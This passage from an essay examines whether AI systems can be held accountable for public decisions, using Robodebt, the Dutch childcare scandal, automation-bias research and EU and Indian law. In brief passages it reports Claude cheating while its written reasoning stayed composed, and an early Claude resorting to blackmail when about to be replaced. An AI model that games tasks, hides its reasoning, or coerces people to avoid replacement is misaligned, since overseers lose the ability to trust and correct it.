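Even if a parliament agrees on the standard a machine should apply and gives it the legal right to decide, some of the machine's decisions will go wrong, and the people they harm will want someone to answer for them. The best-known argument that a machine can't answer for them comes from a 1979 IBM training manual: a computer "can never be held accountable", and therefore "must never make a management decision" (quoted in Bonderud, 2025, *AI decision-making*).

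The maxim has little authority beyond its logic. According to Willison, in *A computer can never be held accountable*, someone found the page among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archivists can't locate another copy. As an argument, it needs a premise that the page leaves out:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Only someone whom others can hold accountable for a management decision should make it.
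3. So a computer must never make a management decision.

Public decisions are not always made by people who must answer for them. Jurors acquit people without explaining why, and voters choose governments by secret ballot. Nobody can punish either for choosing badly. People tolerate this partly because a juror hears one case and a voter has one vote among millions, whereas a ministry that awards every bridge contract for years has far more power.

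A more plausible premise is that *somebody* must be accountable for every such decision, though not necessarily whoever or whatever made it. The maxim's conclusion doesn't follow from that premise, because a machine could award the contracts while a minister answered for them. Whether this would work depends on what accountability involves. An accountable official gives reasons for a decision and can be blamed, sanctioned or dismissed for it.

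### Giving reasons

Language models can write fluent reasons for anything they decide, but it is hard to know whether those reasons produced the decision. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. The judges in the war-crimes experiment did no better, since their opinions never mentioned the defendant's character. But investigators can test a machine in a way they can't test a minister, by running it again on the same file with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, and seeing whether the decision changes.

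If an official gives the reasons instead, she can explain the rules and why the ministry bought the system, but she can only guess at the reasons for the particular decision because she didn't make it. The person affected also loses the chance to argue with whoever decided. An applicant told she missed a deadline can reply that she was in hospital, and a good official then has to think again. A chatbot can hold that conversation too, but one that tends to endorse what people are already inclined to do might accept a bad excuse as readily as a good one.

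### Blame and the ability to feel it

Blame is the part of accountability most closely tied to emotion. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. He called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", because people have them in response to the good will, ill will or indifference of others. Indignation is the same kind of response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is one directed at oneself. Strawson thought holding people responsible largely consists of being prone to these attitudes.

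An excuse such as "he was pushed" removes resentment for one act. With a very young child, or an adult experiencing psychosis, people tend to suspend resentment altogether. They take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat the person as someone to manage, cure or train. Engineers routinely take the same attitude to machines.

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) offers an explanation of why the target of resentment has to be able to feel. Smith noticed that people are briefly angry even with a stone that hurts them, but soon see that this is pointless. He thought a resentful person mainly wants the offender to repent and to recognise that the victim did not deserve such treatment. Some of Strawson's followers, including Gary Watson, similarly understand blame as a demand addressed to someone who can grasp it. An offender who feels guilty has accepted the demand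 and feels its force.

Premise 2 of the argument for machine rule, that machines decide without emotion, counts against the rest of the argument. A machine without emotions can't feel guilt, so the quality that supposedly makes it a better judge also makes it a poor target for the resentment of people it has wronged. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his 2026 encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and do not bear responsibility for consequences.

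Guilt and accountability are less closely connected than they seem, though. Psychopaths feel little guilt, but courts still convict them and their victims still resent them. People also resent companies, which feel nothing. Someone who follows Smith can reply that a psychopath, if Cima and her colleagues are right, at least understands the demand, and that a company contains people who can feel ashamed. A machine might also have functional guilt, an internal state that led it to acknowledge a harm, repair it and behave differently afterwards. That would give Smith's victim most of what he wants. He might still feel cheated if he learned that the machine had sent the same apology to 400,000 other people, but he could have the same complaint about a form letter from a minister.

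The people who make or use a machine can feel guilt, and may deserve to, but usually they can be guilty only of building it carelessly or using it without checking it. The engineer whose program refused a claim had no attitude to the claimant, good or bad, and may not have known that she existed. The claimant can reasonably resent the indifference of the people who set the program running, but no one can admit to having looked at her case and judged it badly, because no one did so.

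### Sanctions and removal

A practical-minded reader may think guilt is irrelevant, because sanctions exist to improve later decisions and can do so without appealing to a conscience. Courts fine companies, which have none. Engineers can retrain a machine, restrict what it does, or shut it down. Retraining could even work better than punishing a minister, since it changes every copy of the machine at once and doesn't depend on remorse.

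This is a persuasive account of how to correct mistakes, but sanctions also help prevent them. A minister who fears for her career has a reason to read the legal advice before she signs. A machine has a similar reason only if it has something to lose. If it wants to avoid shutdown, it has a motive to avoid mistakes, but also a motive to hide them. The early version of Claude that resorted to blackmail did so when it was about to be replaced. A machine with no wish to avoid shutdown has no such motive to hide its mistakes, so engineers can correct it, but they can't deter it by threatening to shut it down.

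The people who make and use the machines have money and careers to lose, so sanctions can deter them. Victims may be satisfied if the sanction falls on people who could have prevented the harm. If it falls on an organisation, the people inside may hardly notice.

A decision-maker can be held accountable through removal only if someone has the power to remove it. By definition, nobody can remove a machine that has final authority in the full sense, so it can't be accountable in this way however well it behaves. The same is true of an absolute monarch. Technically, a machine is easy to replace, since engineers can restore last month's version in an afternoon, while removing a president can take years. But if people can switch the machine off, the people who control the switch have final authority.

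### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may sometimes be nobody who can fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can control it and foresee how it will behave. If a machine changes its own rules through experience, its makers and operators may be able to do neither.

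Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong target, and they can't control what it has learned since. The commander who sent it didn't choose the target. Sparrow argued that blaming the aircraft is no use either, because a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

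Strict liability is an old legal rule for harms that nobody intended. Under it, someone who keeps a tiger pays for the damage if it escapes, however good the cage was. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability extends a version of this rule to defective software. Strict liability gets victims compensated and makes companies careful, but it is designed so that courts don't have to decide whether anyone did wrong, which is often what victims most want to know.

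Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could agree to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Ministers in parliamentary systems already do something similar for their departments. This guarantees that victims have someone to hold responsible, but it can't make that person guilty of a decision she had no part in. It also works only if she has real power over the system. Otherwise she becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system she doesn't really control.

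Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, as Daniel Tigard did in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). One reason is that somebody chose to use the machine. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he chose to drink and then to drive. Similarly, a ministry that uses a system it knows it can't predict is responsible for taking that risk.

This reply covers most of the cases people worry about, but it fails when the risk was worth taking. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 300 benefit claims a year, and a machine that replaces them wrongly refuses 100. The ministry was right to switch, so it is hard to blame the ministry for the 100 wrong refusals, and nobody else made those decisions. This leaves a real gap in accountability, but there are 200 fewer mistakes. Some of the 100 people refused might prefer a careless official they could blame,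 but the 200 who now receive their money presumably prefer the machine.

In practice, there are more often too many people to blame than too few. Bonderud describes a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode that killed a motorcyclist in 2024 while its driver looked at his phone. Police arrested the driver, but one could also blame the company, its programmers or the safety regulator. The consultant Guy Pearce tells Bonderud that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, suggest that he is right.

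### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme Australia began in 2015 to recover overpaid social security benefits. Its software compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference online, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes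 to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the debt to A$6,435. The benefit rates here are invented, but the method and the penalty are real.

The law required officials to use what people had actually earned each fortnight. A royal commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Previously, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting people and, where necessary, their employers. By late 2016, the new system was sending 20,000 notices a week. Many went to old addresses, and a person who didn't reply could be given a debt based on averaged earnings. By the end of January 2017, this had happened to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

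Officials and ministers, not the software, chose to treat averaged income as proof of a debt and to make recipients disprove it. The royal commission described the software as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Cabinet proposal falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts because averaging did not prove them, but the department corrected those cases and carried on with the others. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019.

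The software did simple arithmetic, and people inside the government had foreseen what was wrong with it, so this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But the software removed the compliance officer who might have looked at the woman's file and seen that she had been out of work.

The Australian government answered for Robodebt with refunds and compensation. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded those payments after the scheme collapsed and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which includes relatives made ill by deaths to which a debt had contributed. The wider package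 of measures that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but according to The New Daily (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

Individual officials have been held to account much less for the robodebt scheme. Wong (2024) reported in *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* that an Australian Public Service Commission inquiry found 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The inquiry named only two, both former heads of the department that ran the scheme. ACOSS, the national body for Australian welfare organisations, noted that the commissioner couldn't sanction either of them because they had left the public service.

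The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It pointed out that it could not impose a sanction or grant a remedy, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. It later investigated, and its report *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and one by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they made to the inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal court.

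Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, became prime minister in 2018 while the scheme was still running. In passages that Beach quotes, the royal commission found that Morrison had failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption inquiry cleared him of corruption in March 2026 and attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can neglect his duty without being corrupt, but neither led to a penalty. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account under the scheme, called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

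### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, usually without knowing why the scores were high. The model's data included nationality. Nextens reports that the authority still had the dual nationality of 1.4 million people on file in 2018 and had used such information to estimate the risk of fraud.

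The model could therefore flag a family as suspicious, but officials decided what happened next. They read the law as requiring a parent who couldn't prove part of the childcare costs to repay the whole benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of her own contribution had to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this approach until October 2019. Officials also pursued many families without needing a score from the model, because they suspected a particular childminding agency.

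A learning model that selects people for reasons its users don't know comes closer to what Matthias had in mind. Even so, people chose to give it data on nationality, and they, not a model, decided to demand the whole €10,000.

Dutch politicians answered for the affair more visibly than Australian ones did. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. But the election was only two months away, and Rutte led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

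In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), addressed to the Minister of Finance, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) imposed a fine of €2.75 million. Its chairman called the affair an example of unlawful algorithmic processing that violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The ministry is legally responsible for the data, but taxpayers, including the victims, fund the ministry, so it is hard to see whom such a fine would deter.

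Compensation has been generous but inaccurate. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reports that about 69,000 people applied and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The newspaper NRC then reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims.

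Families are also still waiting for a full settlement. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses, such as a house or a job, and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). In a ruling published that November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

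### Human leaders escape too

Supporters of machine rule can cite both scandals, because humans had final authority throughout and hardly anyone faced personal consequences. If accountability is the reason for keeping people in charge, it should be the accountability they actually face, not the kind described in constitutions. The objection that a machine can't go to prison is weaker when nobody went to prison for Robodebt. A model that applied the law as strictly as GPT-5 did in the car-accident case might even have flagged the problem with averaging at the start.

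That last point is weaker than it seems, because lawyers did object to Robodebt at the start, so the problem was not a lack of legal knowledge. To prevent the scheme, a machine would have needed the power to overrule the minister, and people would then have depended on it to be right about everything else.

The comparison also leaves out what the inquiries achieved. The royal commission questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings, and the public learned who had known what and when. When officials escaped sanctions, people could identify the loophole and propose closing it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law so that the public service could discipline former agency heads. It also recommended giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and requiring agencies to publish the rules their systems follow.

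Progress has been slow. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports one of the Centre's examples, a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results. A bill that would require agencies to explain automated decisions and guarantee a right of review was still before parliament.

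Human accountability is therefore a poor guarantee of good government. The best argument for it is that it can improve, as long as someone can still question, punish and replace whoever decides. This allows a machine to make decisions, if people can appeal them.

### A legal person to blame

If victims need somebody to hold responsible, one solution might be to make the machine a legal person, as companies are. It could then own money, carry insurance and be sued. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

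Pope Leo XIV argued against granting AI systems rights or legal personhood in a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. According to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, he said that doing so risked obscuring human responsibility and leaving victims "to confront a faceless entity". In his view, responsibility belongs to the humans who create the systems. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for* reports that he also called for independent oversight and ways to examine and challenge decisions about AI and remedy the harm they cause.

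To illustrate his worry, suppose the machine that awards bridge contracts is a legal person with €5 million of insurance, and a bridge it approved collapses, causing €40 million of damage. If only the machine is liable, the victims are €35 million short, and the company that sold it and the ministry that relied on it owe nothing. The law could prevent this by making the company and the ministry liable as well, but the victims could have sued them even if the machine were not a legal person. Its personhood would then add only the insurance, which the law could require anyway.

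The Pope's objection to legal personhood for machines is strongest where that personhood would replace human liability. But refusing personhood is not enough to give victims someone to confront. Robodebt's software had no legal standing, yet the officials who set up the scheme left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

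## When a human has the final say only in name

Governments and companies usually answer worries about machine authority by promising that a human will make the final decision. An official who approves 480 of the machine's recommendations a day and has never rejected one satisfies that promise, just as an official who reads every file and often disagrees with the machine does.

### Formal and effective authority

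In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager may have the right to choose between projects but know so little about them that she approves whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes. The same can happen when a machine makes the proposal and a person reviews it. The reviewer has formal final authority if the rules let her overrule the machine and let nobody overrule her. She has effective final authority only if the decision would have gone the other way had she judged the case differently.

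For that she needs time to examine the case, information that doesn't come only from the machine, and enough competence to form a view of her own. She also needs freedom to refuse. The Australian assessors have no such freedom, because they are not allowed to correct their home-care tool. Offices can also limit that freedom less openly, for instance by demanding a page of reasons only from staff who disagree with the machine.

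FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, adds that somebody must have the power to suspend the whole system. Tribunal members could overturn individual robodebts, and did, but they had no authority over the scheme that kept producing them.

If a reviewer sometimes rejects the machine's recommendations, that is evidence that the other conditions hold. If she has approved 10,000 in a row, the recommendations may all have been good, or she may have stopped reading them. An office can find out by planting errors in the recommendations and seeing whether she catches them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary suitcases.

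### A minute per case

Suppose a machine decides 480 benefit claims a day, and one reviewer must approve every decision in an eight-hour shift. She has one minute for each. The machine is right 95% of the time, so 24 decisions are wrong. In 6 of these the mistake is obvious on the screen, such as a birth year of 2091. In 12 she would find the mistake only by reading the file for ten minutes. In the last 6 the file itself is wrong, and she would have to telephone the claimant to find out, which she has no time to do.

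The table compares ways of organising the work. It assumes that she spots every mistake she has time to find.

| Arrangement | Claims she or her colleagues read | Errors caught, at most | Share of the 24 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one minute on every claim | 480 | 6 | 25% |
| One reviewer, ten minutes on 48 random claims | 48 | 1.8 | 7.5% |
| One reviewer, ten minutes on 48 doubtful claims | 48 | 9 | 37.5% |
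| Ten reviewers, ten minutes on every claim | 480 | 18 | 75% |

With a minute per claim, at least three-quarters of the machine's errors go out with a human signature. Properly reading a random sample corrects even fewer errors, but it is a good way to learn how often the machine is wrong. The third row assumes that half of all the errors are in the 48 doubtful claims, where the machine has reported low confidence or the claimant has complained. The reviewer then catches more errors in the same eight hours than she would by glancing at every claim. An appeals system works this way, although it misses people who are too ill or discouraged to appeal.

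### Why people defer

These figures are upper limits, because people often accept a machine's mistake even when they have the means to spot it, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simulated flight. Students working without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to. Those with an aid noticed only 59% when it failed to alert them. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong, they followed it 65% of the time.

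*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes a test at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias, or over-reliance on automated systems, affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

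In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) describe what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person stops deliberating and adopts the machine's answer as their own. They consider it broader than automation bias, which refers to particular mistakes that people make with a tool. They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

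In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its good advice 92.7% of the time and its bad advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. The group with the chatbot was also more confident, at 77% against 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

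The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the harm. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the bad advice would presumably have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. The experiments also recorded people's answers but not their thoughts, which makes it hard to distinguish surrender from ordinary automation bias.

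Later experiments changed the working conditions. Across all the studies, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time. With a 30-second limit, they did so only 6.2% of the time. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This raised the share of bad advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. An office could offer such payments more easily than such feedback, since a reviewer of benefit claims may never learn which of her approvals were wrong.

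If the benefits reviewer caught one in five of the six obvious errors, she would correct about one a day. If she also wrongly overturned just 1% of the machine's 456 correct decisions, she would add four or five errors, and the office would make more mistakes with her than without her. Claims differ from puzzles, and an experienced reviewer would probably catch more of the obvious errors. But when a machine is usually right, even a low rate of mistaken overrides can add as many errors as the correct overrides remove.

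The reviewer may still take the blame for whatever gets past her, which would put her in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone. It is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Straits Times quotes Elish as saying that a human can end up in this role by accident or by design.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. According to The Straits Times, airlines have learnt to encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

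Doctors can lose skills in the same way. A 2025 study cited by Shaw and Nave examined colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists performed without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before AI assistance became routine in their clinics, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But if the effect is real, a reviewer who is competent to overrule a machine when it is introduced may be less able to do so a few years later.

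### Whether overriding the machine helps

When reviewers overrule a machine, they may correct its mistakes or add their own. Bail decisions are a good place to study this, because American judges make many thousands of them a year and courts later record whether each released defendant returned.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They trained an algorithm to predict this, but nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The team therefore relied on some judges being stricter than others and on courts assigning cases more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm choose which of these to jail until the jailing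 rate matched that of a strict judge.

In the simulation, the algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. The team also built a model of the judges' own habits, and following it would have worked better than following the judges. So when judges departed from their usual practice, the reason was more often noise than insight. Kleinberg and colleagues mention mood as a possible cause, which fits the Louisiana football results.

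No judge used that algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied a large American city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. It estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events.

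Barring all judges from overriding the algorithm would therefore improve the average decision but waste the skill of the best tenth. A court with enough data could let only judges with a good record override it, though identifying them might take years. Both bail studies also measure success by what defendants did after their release. If a judge frees a risky defendant to keep her from losing custody of her children, and the defendant then misses a hearing, the release counts as a mistake.

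A human sometimes decides better than the algorithm. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases but not others. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm's recommendations were generally worse than the judge's decisions. How much a human's final say is worth depends heavily on the particular human and machine.

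In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the machine's help 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the machine, probably because they could tell when to distrust it. Combinations did worse on making decisions than on creating content.

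Supporters of machine rule have to show that a machine decides better than a human advised by the machine, and in many of these experiments it did. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so human overrides should improve decisions less often. But researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answer, so the results apply to detecting fake reviews and predicting missed hearings much more than to dividing ambulance money between a city and its villages.

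### Judges with a language model

The largest test so far of AI in real courts gave judges an assistant instead of a recommendation. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. The first group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that can search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. A second group of 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

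Judges who took the specific course submitted about 212 more prompts to the tool than the control group, while those who took the general course submitted only 25 more. The specific course also moved judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to check.

Courts where more judges had the tool and the specific course also closed more cases. A district court where about a fifth of judges had both closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%, than it would have with none. Appeals per thousand closed cases fell very slightly. An AI evaluator compared each judge's opinions from before and after the trial began. It rated the later ones better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the specific course, and in 42% for the control group. Two experienced lawyers who checked a sample agreed with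 the evaluator about as often as they agreed with each other.

The increase in closed cases looks too large. If it all came from the fifth of judges with the tool, they must each have closed over 30% more cases, yet they sent the chatbot only about one prompt for every five cases they decided. The benefit may have spread to their colleagues, or the estimate may be too high. The estimate comes from comparing districts over a single year after the rollout began, and is weaker evidence than the comparisons between individual judges.

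The trial also does not show whether the judges kept effective authority. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet tell whether higher courts reversed more of the decisions, and they did not test whether judges noticed when the chatbot was wrong. Conditions for checking its work were fairly good. The average judge reported 16.2 hours of legal research and writing a week and 115 decisions a month, or about 37 minutes per case, which is enough time to open a footnote and check that a precedent exists.

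### How oversight rules can protect bad systems

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everybody follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and cites evidence that people are bad at the tasks these policies give them, such as spotting a machine's errors and knowing when to overrule it. A policy that permits a risky algorithm only if a human oversees it therefore relies on a safeguard that probably won't work. The safeguard still reassures officials and the public, so the government adopts systems it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the person who approved the decision.

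Green wants to move the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency could use the system. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the human.

This demand is sound, and an agency could start to meet it cheaply by testing reviewers with planted errors. But the agency should have to make the same case for the officials whom the machine would replace. If those officials make more mistakes than the machine, blocking the machine because its reviewer catches few errors would leave more people wrongly refused. Green's argument is strongest where the machine is no better than the officials and people trust it mainly because a human reviews its decisions.

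### What the law requires

European law already makes a version of the distinction between formal and effective authority. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a company can't escape the rule just by having an employee click "approve".

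The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend, so a human could formally have the last word. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), disagreement delayed a vote due on 29 June 2026, and on 1 July the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

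The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop them. These systems include many that governments use in courts and welfare offices. A separate article requires organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover most of what effective authority needs, but they set no minimum time per case. Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. If Parasuraman and Manzey were right that instructions don't prevent the bias, an overseer could be aware of it and still approve the claim.

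Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which can detain the person, where it considers the rule disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. It will apply to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial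 Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and leave all questions of law, fact and justice to judges. No court could reach a decision through an algorithm alone, and judges would have to independently evaluate any AI output on a judgment or sentence. The draft would also ban risk scores for bail, which would rule out an algorithm like Kleinberg's however well it worked.

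Other parts of the draft have the opposite effect. An officer who uses an AI tool would have to take reasonable care to verify its output, but could skip this if she recorded her reasons in writing. Courts would have to presume in favour of adopting AI responsibly, and give written reasons for restricting a tool. The officer would also be solely accountable for decisions she made with AI, and could not excuse a plainly wrong one by saying the system had invented a precedent or was impossible to understand. This would stop judges from blaming the machine, but a judge with a huge caseload and a court that encourages her to use the tool would be in Elish's crumple zone.

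The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026. The Indian Express's *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026) explains that the rules will bind a court only once the relevant chief justice announces a starting date. In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft.

### Warheads and targets

The AI Act does not cover military systems, for which governments mostly rely on policy statements. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, but these statements vary in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use the weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only that humans should control the decision itself.

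The word "informing" matters because a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning has formal authority over the launch but may have no way of checking whether the missiles are real. In 1983 the person best placed to check was Stanislav Petrov, who had no authority to launch anything. A country could replace everyone in Petrov's position with a machine and still say truthfully that a human decides. These statements are also political promises, which no outside body can inspect or enforce.

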